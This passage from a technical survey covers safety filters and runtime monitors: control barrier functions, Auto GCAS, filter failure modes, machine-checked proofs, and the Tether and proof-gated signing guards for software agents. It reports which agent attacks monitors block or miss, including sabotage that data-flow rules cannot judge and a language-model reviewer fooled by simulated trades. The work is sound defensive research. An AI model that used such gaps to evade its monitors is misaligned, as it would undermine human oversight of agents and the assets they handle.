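| Simplex | A trusted controller and the region it can recover from | A check of the state | All control near the edge of that region |

A designer can shift computation between the design stage and run time but can't avoid it. The margin function from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, for example, can serve as b and describes nearly the largest safe set, but nearly all of its computation happens in advance. A predictive filter does most of its computation while the machine is running. Jun and Joa's took about 80 milliseconds per step on a desktop computer, in a simulation where the car needed a new command every 100 milliseconds. That is nearly 3,000 times as long as the motor drive's slowest computation. The two tasks are very different, but a predictive filter that slow couldn't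 run the motor.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been in service with the US Air Force since late 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet before the system pulled it out of the dive.

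According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system, which the company helped develop, has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The page still describes plans for 2019 and 2020 as future, so the count may be old. However, the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026, when she announced that Israel would install the system (NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026)). The US Navy also plans to fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

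Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the 3/n rule, this implies a failure rate of at most about 0.2% in similar conditions. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says that crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground cause three quarters of F-16 deaths, and that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. A count of saves can't confirm the 98% figure, because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

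Auto GCAS is an imperfect filter by design. Airman Magazine lists its requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots fly low on purpose, and an unwanted climb in combat could kill them. The pilot can also override the system. That makes sense for a trained human, but if an AI pilot could use the same override, the filter would guarantee nothing about its actions.

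The filter on the X-62 also supervised a human. Despite its 100% success rate, the measured load on the pilot overshot the limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g. The researchers had enforced these limits by capping the command, which in their model is enough to keep the load itself within them. In an earlier simulation of the same aircraft, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a barrier-function filter over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning and had it avoid another aircraft.

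### A learned driver at a simulated crossroads

Park and colleagues tested their predictive filter on a learned controller for a crossroads without traffic lights. The controller is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Its developers trained it on recorded data to get vehicles across quickly while reducing collisions. It chooses the acceleration of each vehicle, and the vehicles follow fixed paths. The researchers ran 100 new cases with each number of vehicles:

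| Vehicles | Cases with a collision, no filter | Cases with a collision, with filter | Cases in which the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 21 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 38 |

The filter prevented every collision, but it also intervened in cases that would have ended well without it. With five vehicles, at least 23 of the 38 interventions were of this kind. Some are unavoidable, because the filter can't predict what the controller will propose next and has to act when the last safe plan is about to become unavailable. Others may have occurred because the sampling missed a safe plan.

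One hundred simulated cases without a collision on their own rule out only a collision rate above about 3%. The proof gives a stronger guarantee, but it assumes that the vehicles move exactly as the model predicts, and the simulation used the same kind of simple model. The filter also controlled every vehicle at the crossroads, whereas a filter on real roads would have to allow for drivers it can't control.

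### Whether filtering costs performance

Oh and colleagues proved in 2025 that a safety filter need not make a learned policy perform worse, although many researchers have assumed that it does. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so every action the policy takes during training has a safe effect. Their theorem shows that the system stays safe throughout training, and that any learning algorithm that reliably converges in ordinary environments of this kind also converges in the filtered one. It also shows that a policy within ε of the best possible return in the filtered environment is, when run through the same filter, within ε of the best return any safe policy can achieve.

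The third part holds because a perfect filter never interferes with a policy that is already safe, so the best safe policy gets the same return with the filter as without it. The filter makes every other policy's actions safe before they reach the machine, so no other policy can do better than the best safe one. The highest return is therefore the same in both settings.

The theorem requires a perfect filter that never changes, and every training run must start inside the largest control invariant set. The rules of the environment and the rewards must also stay the same over time, and the rewards must be bounded. The theorem covers the end result of training but not how long training takes.

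The comparison is with the best *safe* policy. A policy that is allowed to break the rules can achieve a higher return than any filtered policy. This makes some measured losses hard to interpret. In Jun and Joa's parking tests, the average return was 528 without a filter and 366 with their filter when a wall blocked the preferred route. But they measured the 528 with no obstacles in the car park, so part of the difference comes from having to drive around obstacles.

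Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot car with two tasks: reaching a goal between pillars, and driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. One of their filters simulated a learned backup policy and accepted a proposal only if the car could still come to a stop. It allowed no violations in any of five training runs on either task. A second filter, which relied on a learned estimate of the safety margin, allowed some violations but fewer than the two unfiltered methods. Policies trained with either filter finished with returns at least as high as those trained without one. On the circle task, the first filter also sped up learning considerably, probably because the policy spent less time on crashes. Neither filter was perfect, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to these results, but they suggest that a good approximation can be enough.

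Adding a filter only after training is another matter. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, had simulated four-legged robots play a game in which an attacker tries to reach a line and a defender tries to stop it. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses at once. The researchers trained policies in four ways without a filter, then added the same learned filter to each:

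| How the policy learned to be safe | Games won, without → with filter | Games without a violation, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Training run ends at a violation | 68.1% → 46.0% | 69.7% → 69.1% |
| Penalty for each violation | 51.4% → 41.6% | 68.9% → 76.6% |
| Violation budget with an adaptive penalty | 63.0% → 49.5% | 67.6% → 75.7% |
| Violation budget enforced at each update | 22.3% → 30.6% | 46.9% → 71.4% |
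| Trained with the filter throughout | 77.5% (with filter) | 87.9% (with filter) |

Three of the four policies won fewer games with the filter, even though a violation means an instant loss. They had never trained with it, so they kept proposing unsafe moves, and the constant corrections made them play worse. In a second game, where both robots race to the opposite end, the filter made much less difference. It lowered one policy's win rate by 4.7 points and raised the others'. The policy trained with the filter won the most in both games.

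Wu and colleagues also extend the theorem to games between two players. If both train with perfect filters and neither can improve against the other, neither could do better by switching to a different safe policy. The result does not cover an opponent willing to break the rules. Their learned filter was also far from perfect, since the robot still committed a violation in about one game in eight. On real hardware, the robot played a human for ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender. It succeeded in seven rounds in each role, and committed no violation in eight rounds as attacker and nine as defender.

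A filter that forbids too much, like the reserve's flat payout limit of 2 a day, will reduce performance even if the policy trains with it. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same effect with a learned filter for a cart that balances a pole. Without the part of the training that discourages unnecessary corrections, the filter still worked, but the cart performed worse.

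Training with a filter also requires choosing whether the policy learns from the action it proposed or the one the filter executed. Suppose the policy proposes a speed of 5, the filter executes 2, and the result is good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises recording the executed action, because otherwise the policy attributes to 5 a result that came from 2. Oh and colleagues record the proposal, since proposing 5 does lead to that result in the filtered environment. *FAITH* (2026) also updates its policy from proposals, with no safety term in the reward. Both choices are consistent, but learning from proposals gives the policy no incentive to stop proposing 5.

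*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy that learns from the executed actions may also come to rely on the filter. It describes adding a safety term to the training, so that the policy learns to propose safe actions directly. That term can conflict with the task, and the theorem shows that it is unnecessary as long as a perfect filter stays in place. An operator can replace the policy at any time and keep the guarantee. But a policy trained without the safety term is tied to its filter, so an operator who replaces the filter may have to retrain the policy to get the same performance back.

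## How safety filters fail even when the model is right

A safety filter's guarantee holds only while a safe action exists, and it covers only the rule that the filter enforces. So even with an exact model, a filter can run out of safe actions, keep the system from ever reaching its goal, or protect one quantity while another grows without limit.

### When no safe action exists

Paying nothing may not keep the reserve fund safe if refunds can make its revenue negative. If daily revenue can be as low as −3, a payout from a fund holding x is safe only if it is at most x − 23. At the floor of 20 that limit is −3, so even a payout of 0 could leave the fund with 17. A larger buffer only delays the problem. Even with no payouts, a fund that starts with 50 reaches its floor after ten of the worst days in a row and falls below it on the eleventh.

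No filter can fix this, so the owner has to change the system. The owner could add a new action, such as drawing up to 3 a day from a credit line, or use a contract that limits total refunds to, for example, 60. With that limit, the fund can hold the unclaimed part of that amount in reserve.

Two rules can also conflict even though the controller could obey either one alone. Suppose the car approaching the wall has a lorry close behind it and must not brake harder than 3 m/s². At 20 m/s and 50 m from the wall, the car breaks neither rule, and full braking would stop it in 40 m. But if it brakes at 3 m/s², it is still moving at 15.8 m/s when the wall is 25 m away, and it can then avoid a crash only by braking at 5 m/s², which breaks the lorry rule. A designer has to compute one invariant set from both rules. Here, that set contains only states from which braking at 3 m/s² stops the car in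 time, so at 20 m/s the car must be at least 66.7 m from the wall.

### Testing for conflicts in advance

When the action is a single number, each linear rule and each actuator limit sets a lower or upper bound on it. An action that satisfies all of them exists exactly when the largest lower bound is no greater than the smallest upper bound.

With several action variables, the rules take the form Mu ≤ d, with one row per rule. By Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, they have no solution exactly when

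λᵀM = 0 and λᵀd < 0 for some λ ≥ 0

In other words, some non-negative multiples of the rules add up to a contradiction. For example, u ≤ 2 and −u ≤ −2.6 add up to 0 ≤ −0.6.

Those two bounds come from an example in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). The action u is an acceleration between −2 and 2, and five rules limit the position p and the velocity v. One rule says that p + v must be at least −1. With b = p + v + 1, the barrier condition becomes u ≥ −v − αb. The state p = 2, v = −2.8 obeys all five rules, but with α = 1 the condition requires an acceleration of at least 2.6, which exceeds the maximum of 2.

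The filter has no solution there, but the system can still be kept safe. Accelerating at 2 brings it to rest after 1.4 seconds, and b never falls below 0.04 on the way. The barrier condition is stricter than safety requires, and raising α to 4 would lower the required acceleration to exactly 2. At p = 1.8 and the same velocity, b is zero, so changing α has no effect. The required acceleration is 2.8, and no admissible action keeps the system within the safety rule.

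Some filters adjust α while they run. In *SafeSpace* (2026), the optimisation chooses the decay rate along with the action. That would work for the first state but not the second. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) simulates a system that must stay between two position limits but cannot. Doubling the constant when the filter had no allowed action left helped only briefly, and the system left its limits even when it braked as hard as possible from the beginning.

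Designers would rather know before operation that the filter will always have a solution. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues write the feasibility test as a set of linear inequalities in the state. They prove that such an inequality holds throughout a region with flat sides by using a linear program to find non-negative multiples of the region's own inequalities that together imply it. In the example, they first halved a constant in the two rules that limit position alone, which removed fast approaches to the position limits from the certified region. They then used the program to show that any shared value of at least 7/19 for the remaining constant leaves an action available everywhere in the smaller region. The filter also keeps the state in that region, so it always has an action available.

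Mousavi, Tan and Ames (2026), in *From Vertices to Convex Hulls*, check only the corners of a region. If the rules are linear in the state and action together, a weighted average of actions that satisfy the rules at the corners also satisfies them at the same weighted average of the corner states.

The gap between the two bounds also measures how much freedom the filter has left. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (Fikri, 2026) computes this gap with an allowance for disturbances. In simulations of a two-wheeled balancing robot with a motor limit of 1.18 newton-metres, the filter always had a solution in the 16 extreme cases of model uncertainty, but the gap shrank to 0.007. Designers can also use the method to calculate how strong a motor must be to keep the gap from closing in a chosen region. Unlike the linear program's certificate, the method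 doesn't prove that the robot stays in that region.

### A robot stuck behind an obstacle

A filter can keep a robot safe by stopping it forever. Suppose a robot moves in a plane by choosing its velocity, and its target is at (0, 0). At the point (x, y), its policy proposes the velocity (−x, −y), which leads straight to the target. A round obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (3, 0). If the robot starts at (6, 0), it stops at (4, 0), because the filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the obstacle, and at (4, 0) the entire velocity points into it.

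Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give the exact condition for such a point, called an *undesired equilibrium*. For a robot that chooses its velocity, the condition is

b(x) = 0 and π(x) = −c∇b(x) for some c > 0

At these points, the robot is at the boundary and its policy π proposes to drive straight into the obstacle. Their locations do not depend on α or the formula for b, so tuning the filter's constant cannot remove them.

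With this policy the stuck point is unstable, so a robot slightly to one side of the line slides around the obstacle and reaches its target. Now suppose the policy corrects sideways errors six times as strongly and proposes (−x, −6y). Without the obstacle, the robot still reaches the target from everywhere. With the obstacle, there are two more stuck points, at (3.6, 0.8) and (3.6, −0.8), and the one at (4, 0) becomes stable. A robot touching the obstacle anywhere between the two new points slides to (4, 0) and stays there.

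Mestres, Chen and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If a policy would reach the target from every starting position without the filter, a single bounded obstacle in a plane creates an odd number of stuck points, with one more unstable point than stable points. The proof assumes that every stuck point is either stable or a saddle, which attracts the robot from some directions and repels it in others. At least one stuck point therefore always exists, and the best a designer can hope for is a single unstable one that almost no starting position leads to. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) had already shown in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that stable stuck points can appear with a linear system and one convex obstacle.

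Training the policy with the filter in place can achieve that best case. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), the initial policy had a stable stuck point that trapped robots that started from a range of positions. After training, every simulated robot reached the target.

A policy that depends only on the state proposes the same velocity whenever the robot is at a stuck point, so the robot never leaves. An operator who can't retrain the policy needs another way to free the robot. For teams of robots, *FORMULA* (2026) uses a separate program that detects low speed combined with strong safety corrections, then shifts the robots' target formation without changing the safety rule. Robots can also block one another. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026)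 encode how much each robot yields to the others, and derive conditions on these preferences and on the robots' own controllers that rule out deadlock.

### Cycles and instability

A filtered system can also keep moving forever without reaching its target. In a plane with finitely many obstacles, a large enough α rules out cycles, but Mestres, Chen and colleagues construct a three-dimensional example with a cycle for every α. The obstacle is a ball of radius 1 whose centre is 2 away from the target. The robot would spiral in to the target without the filter, but the filter can keep it circling on the far side of the ball, once every 6.3 seconds. This cycle is unstable, so a small push ends it, but a push towards the middle of the circle sends the robot to a stable point where it gets stuck.

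A filter can destabilise a system even when there is no obstacle to get stuck on. It in effect switches between two controllers, the policy's own and the one that results when the filter intervenes. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) cites a model of two flexibly connected masses in which each controller is stable on its own but the combination is not, as in the switching example.

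*Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) gives a stability test for linear systems with one flat limit. The matrix A₀ describes the motion when the filter does not intervene, and Ã describes the motion when it does. If both are stable and the product A₀Ã has no negative real eigenvalue, they share a quadratic Lyapunov function, and the system returns to its operating point from every starting state. If Ã has a positive real eigenvalue, some trajectories grow without limit. Standard optimisation software can search for a controller that passes the test.

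The test applies to a known linear policy, and the remedy is to redesign that policy, so neither can be used with an AI component that might propose any action. A filter can guarantee safety for every proposal, but it can guarantee progress only with some assumption about the proposals or a trusted controller that can take over.

### When protecting one quantity lets another grow

Suppose revenue is 2 a day and the fund receives invoices for 3 a day. Once the reserve is at its floor of 20, the filter allows a payout of only 2 a day. The reserve then stays at 20 indefinitely, while unpaid invoices grow by 1 a day.

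Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, study this kind of failure. Their simplest example has three state variables and one action:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = u, dx₃/dt = 3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃

The rule is that x₁ must not be negative. The action affects x₁ only through x₂, so the filter applies the barrier condition twice, with constants 2 and 3, which gives

μ = u + 5x₂ + 6x₁ ≥ 0

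Here μ is the amount by which the action exceeds the filter's minimum. If μ is held constant, x₁ settles at μ/6 and x₂ at zero. The remaining variable x₃, which the rule does not mention, then follows

dη/dt = aη + μ/2

where η is another name for x₃. With a = −1, η settles at μ/2, so a μ of 7.5 leads to 3.75. With a = 1, any positive η grows at least as fast as eᵗ, from 1 to more than 22,000 in ten seconds. Only a negative μ could bring it down, and the filter forbids that.

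A system meets the *minimum-phase condition* if some nonnegative μ, which may depend on η, brings η to a steady value. Choi and colleagues show that a linear system with one action meets this condition exactly when η settles on its own, which here means a < 0. The condition makes it possible to keep the whole state bounded, but the filter may still accept actions that don't.

Either the rule or the filter can cause the failure. With a = 1, the difference x₃ − x₁ changes at the rate (x₃ − x₁) + 4x₁. If x₃ starts above x₁, this difference grows exponentially for as long as x₁ is not negative, so no controller can both obey the rule and keep the state bounded. Mestres, Chen and colleagues prove that every linear system with fewer actions than state variables has some safety rule with this effect. But in Choi and colleagues' simulation, the unfiltered controller kept x₁ non-negative and reached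 its target. The filter intervened because x₁ was falling faster than the filter's constants allowed, and x₃ then grew without limit. Larger constants would let x₁ fall faster and could prevent this growth from some of these states.

A second action that directly affects x₃ solves the problem in the example, because the filter can use it to shrink x₃. Another remedy is a constraint that forces an energy-like function of the neglected variables to decrease. Choi and colleagues tried this on a simulated cart with a pole that must stay within 60 degrees of upright. An ordinary filter kept the pole within its limit but let the cart drift away. With the extra constraint and a motor at the pole's joint, the cart stopped drifting and the pole still reached its target angle of 55 degrees.

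The extra stability constraint can conflict with the safety rule, which again leaves the filter with no solution. Designers often relax the stability constraint when that happens, but the drift can then return. Choi and colleagues prove that the two never conflict if the system meets a strong form of the minimum-phase condition, the filter's constants are large enough, and the designer uses the energy-like function from their proof.

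### Slack variables

A filter whose optimisation has no solution returns no action at all, so designers often add a *slack variable* s, which lets the filter break the barrier condition at a price. For the robot at position 8 that must not pass 10, the filter would

minimise (u − 5)² + ps² subject to u ≤ 2 + s

The solution is s = 3/(1 + p). With p = 100, the filter allows a speed of 2.03, even though a speed of 2 was available and would have met the condition. If the AI component keeps proposing 5, the robot settles at 10.05, beyond its limit. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that a squared penalty generally leaves some slack at every finite weight, and that the safety guarantee applies only while the slack is zero.

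This kind of slack is easy to avoid. For this robot, a penalty proportional to s with a weight of at least 10 keeps the slack at zero as long as no proposal exceeds 5. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026), on uncrewed boats, adds slack only to the constraints that leave the optimisation without a solution. Rostomyan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the slack and enlarge the safety margin to match. Moving the limit in the filter to 9.95 would make the robot settle at 10.

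No penalty, however large, can remove slack that comes from actuator limits. If the condition requires an acceleration of 2.6 and the maximum is 2, the slack is at least 0.6. Rostomyan and colleagues find the same in their controller, where part of the slack comes from the robots' limited braking. *Constrained Flow Matching via Lagrangian Dual Flows* (2026) treats the need for slack as a sign that the designer doesn't have a true barrier function. Its relaxed filter, which steered the output of a generative model, sometimes broke the constraints or diverged.

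### Refusing to act

It may seem safer to reject a doubtful proposal and do nothing. But the system keeps moving, so doing nothing is also an action, and it has to pass the same test as any other. If u₀ is the action that results from a refusal, then f(x, u₀, w) must be in S for every disturbance w. For the reserve, a refusal means paying nothing, and for the car it means keeping the same speed until the next check, 0.1 seconds later:

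| State now | Worst state after a refusal | Is refusing safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve of 20, revenue at least 2 | 22 | Yes |
| Reserve of 20, revenue as low as −3 | 17 | No |
| Car at 20 m/s, 42 m from the wall | 40 m, 20 m/s | Yes, once |
| Car at 20 m/s, 41 m from the wall | 39 m, 20 m/s | No |

A shutdown repeats a refusal indefinitely, so it is safe only if every later state is safe too. Shutting down is safe for a parked car but not for a hovering drone. It can also be unsafe for a lending pool. Suppose an operator pauses liquidations while a borrower owes 84 against collateral worth 100. If the collateral loses 20% of its value during the pause, it will be worth 80, which is 4 less than the debt.

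A fallback therefore has to take over while it can still keep the system safe, as the stored plan in a predictive filter and the trusted controller in a Simplex architecture do. *SafeSpace* combines the safe sets of several backup controllers, accounting for actuator limits, so that the AI component can operate in more states before a backup has to take over.

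## Machine-checked proofs, from vehicles to software agents

A safety filter is only as reliable as the formula it applies, and it is easy to get that formula slightly wrong. In a *machine-checked proof*, a program verifies every step, so an overlooked case blocks the proof before anyone relies on the formula. Engineers have built such proofs for vehicles whose controllers may choose freely within limits, and researchers are now building them around software agents, which act by running commands and signing transactions.

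### What each tool proves

| Tool | What the user supplies | What it establishes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover (KeYmaera X, Lean, Rocq) | A statement and the steps of a proof | The statement follows from the definitions, even for infinitely many states | Somebody has to find the proof |
| Constraint solver (Z3) | A formula | Whether any values satisfy the formula, with an example if so | It can run out of time |
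| Model checker (TLC) | A model, usually with finitely many states | Whether any sequence of steps breaks a rule, with the sequence if so | The number of states grows very fast |

A constraint solver proves a rule by showing that no values break it, as in the lending-protocol proofs.

Model checkers are especially good at finding errors that depend on the order of events. *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?* (Eisele, 2026) describes one that found how two callers could both reserve the last item in an inventory. The cash reserve has the same weakness if two agents share it. Suppose the reserve holds 25, so the largest safe payout is 7, and each agent checks the limit and then pays 7. These four steps can occur in six orders, and in four of them both agents check before either pays. The reserve then pays out 14 and can end the day at 13, below its floor of 20. Combining the check and the payment into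 a single step that nothing can interrupt prevents this. Agents often issue several tool calls at once, and InfoQ (2026) warns that a policy that works for calls in sequence can fail when they run in parallel.

### A car that stays safe under any choice its guard allows

KeYmaera X, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, is a theorem prover for hybrid systems such as the supervised car. A core of fewer than 2,000 lines of code checks every proof step, so a mistake in the much larger code that searches for proofs cannot produce a false theorem.

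The user describes the system as a short program. For the car approaching a wall, it could be:

1. The AI component picks any acceleration a from −5 to 3 m/s².
2. If a fails the guard, the supervisor replaces it with −5.
3. The car moves with that acceleration for at most 0.1 seconds and never rolls backwards.
4. Steps 1 to 3 repeat any number of times.

Step 1 assigns an arbitrary value to a, so a proof has to cover every choice of a. The theorem is that if d ≥ v²/10 at the start, then d ≥ 0 after every possible run.

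The guard follows from the car's margin, d − v²/10. While the car covers a distance s, its margin falls by (1 + a/5)s. In 0.1 seconds it covers 0.1v + 0.005a, which suggests this guard:

d − v²/10 ≥ (1 + a/5)(0.1v + 0.005a)

At 20 m/s it requires 43.2 m for an acceleration of 3 and 42 m for holding speed, as before.

The inductive invariant of a loop is called a *loop invariant*. Here it is again d ≥ v²/10, and it leads to three *proof obligations*:

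1. The invariant holds at the start, which the theorem assumes.
2. The invariant implies safety, which is true because v²/10 is never negative.
3. Each pass preserves the invariant, whatever the AI component picks.

Only the third takes work to prove. If the supervisor brakes, 1 + a/5 is zero and the margin stays the same. If the AI component's choice passes the guard, the margin is lowest when the car has travelled furthest, and the guard seems to already account for that distance.

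It has not always done so. Suppose the car is 4 mm from the wall at 0.2 m/s, and the AI component picks −4. Both sides of the guard are zero, so the guard accepts. But the car needs 5 mm to stop at that rate, so it hits the wall. The guard misses this because the car would have stopped after 0.05 seconds, but the formula 0.1v + 0.005a treats it as rolling backwards for the remaining 0.05 seconds. A solver searching for values that satisfy the guard but break the invariant would return a case like this one, which thousands of simulated approaches at ordinary speeds would miss.

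The designer repairs the guard by replacing 0.1v + 0.005a with the true stopping distance, v²/(2|a|), whenever the car would stop before the next check. The third obligation then holds, so the theorem holds for runs of any length.

The fallback in step 2 also ensures that the program can always continue, because full braking always preserves the invariant. Without a fallback, a guard that rejected every action would leave no runs, so the theorem would be true but worthless.

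### From the guard to a runtime monitor

The repaired guard depends only on d, v and a, so the car's computer can evaluate it before each action. The proof also assumes that the car moves as the equations predict, and the computer can check this after each action. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed for this family of provers, derives both checks from the model, along with a proof that they are correct.

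For example, a car at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² should be doing 19.5 m/s at the next check. If it is doing 19.6, the brakes are delivering only 4 m/s² and the theorem no longer applies. The monitor can then switch to a fallback, as in a Simplex architecture. Here, though, the fallback relies on the same weak brakes, so detecting the problem does not guarantee that the car will stop in time.

Nathan Fulton and Platzer used such monitors in 2018 to restrict a reinforcement learning agent. The agent chooses only among actions the monitor accepts, both during and after training, so the theorem covers every policy it might learn, including the poor ones it tries first. If the observed motion contradicts the model, the proof behind the monitor no longer applies, and their method lets the agent try other actions. No theorem covers those actions either, so a cautious designer might prefer a fixed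 emergency response.

### Tether's policy for agents that run commands

Two short equations describe the car, but the effects of a shell command (a text instruction to an operating system) are much harder to predict. A one-line command can start a script that reads any file and sends it anywhere. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt any action, and puts enforcement entirely outside it. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) do the same, but judge each command by what it does when it runs.

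Tether runs the command on a disposable copy of the file system and holds its network requests at a proxy. It records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying or uploading. If the policy allows these actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the network requests; otherwise it discards both. The user's files therefore stay unchanged if Tether refuses a command, whereas a moving car does not stop when an action is refused.

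The state consists of the agent's privilege level, a label for every file and network address, and a label for the information in the agent's working memory. The confidentiality labels, from lowest to highest, are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret, and a second set of labels records whether data is trusted. When the agent reads a file, the agent's label rises to at least the file's, and when it writes to a file, the file's label rises to at least the agent's. Copying a file passes its label to the copy without changing the agent's label.

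Suppose an agent uploads a public report to an outside website, which the policy allows. It then overwrites the report with a sensitive inventory, which is also allowed but changes the report's label to Sensitive. When the agent repeats the same upload command, Tether blocks it. A fixed list of permitted commands would have to allow both uploads or block both.

System calls do not reveal exactly where each piece of data went, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether conservatively treats the second as containing data from the first.

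### What Lean checked, and what the tests showed

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language inside Lean, so the definition that runs as the monitor is the same one the proofs cover. They proved that adding a permissive rule never cancels a denial, that nothing can override a policy marked as required, that the order of the rules does not matter, and that a denied action leaves the security state unchanged.

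They also proved seven invariants of the 24-rule policy used in their tests, for runs of any length. One is that secret data never enters the agent's working memory. Only two actions can raise the agent's label: reading a resource and receiving data from the network. The policy denies both when the source is Secret, so if the agent's label starts at Sensitive or below, every allowed action keeps it there. This makes the property inductive. Other invariants keep secret data on the local network and prevent an agent that has read untrusted data from gaining higher privileges.

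Amazon Web Services' Dogwood uses rules about the history of an agent's actions instead of labels. According to InfoQ, the automated analysis available for Cedar, Amazon's older policy language, doesn't work on these rules, and checking them can take longer as the log of actions grows.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two collections of coding tasks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. They compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, and tested Auto Mode both with its default rules and with Tether's policy added:

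| Monitor | Attacks blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Honest runs blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Attacks blocked, LinuxArena | Honest runs blocked, LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 |
| Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 |
| Auto Mode, with the policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 |

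Blocking all 344 attacks rules out a miss rate above about 0.9% on similar runs. But the researchers had refined the policy by replaying benchmark runs, so new attacks might succeed more often. The table also leaves out runs with actions that Tether cannot model. About 28% of runs in the first collection and 22% in the second require judging content, such as whether an edit to a permitted file is sabotage, which no rule about data flows can do. Many others use databases or background processes, which a stricter policy can block but not track in detail.

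Tether blocked 4.7% of honest runs. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, it would stop about 47 honest runs for every attack. Most of the 74 false alarms involved unrequested edits to protected files, which an operator might well want to know about. Another 17 came from commands such as a search through every folder, which opens secret files even if the agent never uses their contents.

### Proof-gated signing

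A disposable copy can't protect a financial agent from changes that other people can make to the market between the check and the transaction. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) calls this *state drift*. For example, a token's owner might raise its transfer fee just after a wallet has simulated a sale.

Ghosh's guard, which holds the signing key, simulates the proposed transaction and calculates its effect on the wallet. A constraint solver then checks that the loss is at most $25 plus 3% of the value sent out, for every price within 0.5% of the current one. Approved payments count as neither a loss nor value sent out. The guard also computes *post-conditions*, such as the least amount of each token the wallet must receive, and the solver proves that any outcome meeting them satisfies the policy. The wallet runs the transaction and checks the post-conditions in a single step, cancelling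 the whole transaction if any of them fails.

Suppose an agent offers 10,000 USDC, a dollar token, for WETH at $2,500 each. The worst case has USDC at $1.005 and WETH at $2,487.50, and the limit is then $326.50. The guard first tries to allow a 1% shortfall in the amount received:

| WETH received in simulation | Cost at current prices | Worst loss with a 1% shortfall | Worst loss with no shortfall | Result |
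|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.96 | $100 | $298 | $200 | Signed, must receive at least 3.92 |
| 3.92 | $200 | $397 | $299 | Signed, must receive at least 3.92 |
| 3.90 | $250 | $446 | $349 | Refused |

The guard rejects the last trade even though it costs only 2.5%, because the loss could exceed the limit at some prices within the price band. If another trader's purchase after signing cuts the wallet's proceeds to 3.90, the first two transactions fail and the wallet keeps its 10,000 USDC.

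The guarantee therefore fixes the amounts that change hands, no matter how the blockchain changes before execution, but it covers their value only within the price band. If WETH loses 5% of its value everywhere before the trade goes through, the wallet can receive every token it was promised and still lose more than the policy allows.

Ghosh tested the guard on a test blockchain with 140 harmful scenarios and 120 harmless ones. It prevented harm in 131 of the harmful scenarios and allowed 117 of the harmless ones. A version that simulated transactions without adding post-conditions prevented 58% of the harmful scenarios, and a list of approved contracts and recipients prevented 71%. In 50 scenarios, the attacker acted between the check and the transaction. The attacker gained nothing in any of these against the full guard, while the simulation-only version missed all 50. Ghosh designed both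 the guard and the attacks, so these rates do not predict performance against attacks designed by other people.

A language model asked to review a smaller set of attacks prevented 58% of them. Showing it the simulation helped it spot a fake exchange but made it worse at catching attacks in which the attacker replaces an exchange's program after the check. It approved two of five such attacks without the simulation and all five with it, because the simulated trade looked harmless.

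The guard added a median of about 41,000 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computation, or 46% for these small transactions. At 10 gwei per unit and $2,500 per ether, that costs about $1. Each check took about 0.16 seconds. The guarantee excludes assets that the guard does not track, such as NFTs, and permissions that the agent signs outside a transaction. It also depends on a suitable policy, a correct price band, tokens that report correct balances, and an agent that cannot access the signing key.

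### Spending reserves for agents

All nine harmful scenarios that the guard failed to prevent were slow drains. The agent made 20 to 30 swaps on an exchange that kept about 1.8% of each, a loss within the limit for a single transaction. Only a budget for the whole session stopped the drains, limiting the attacker to less than $4,800 each time.

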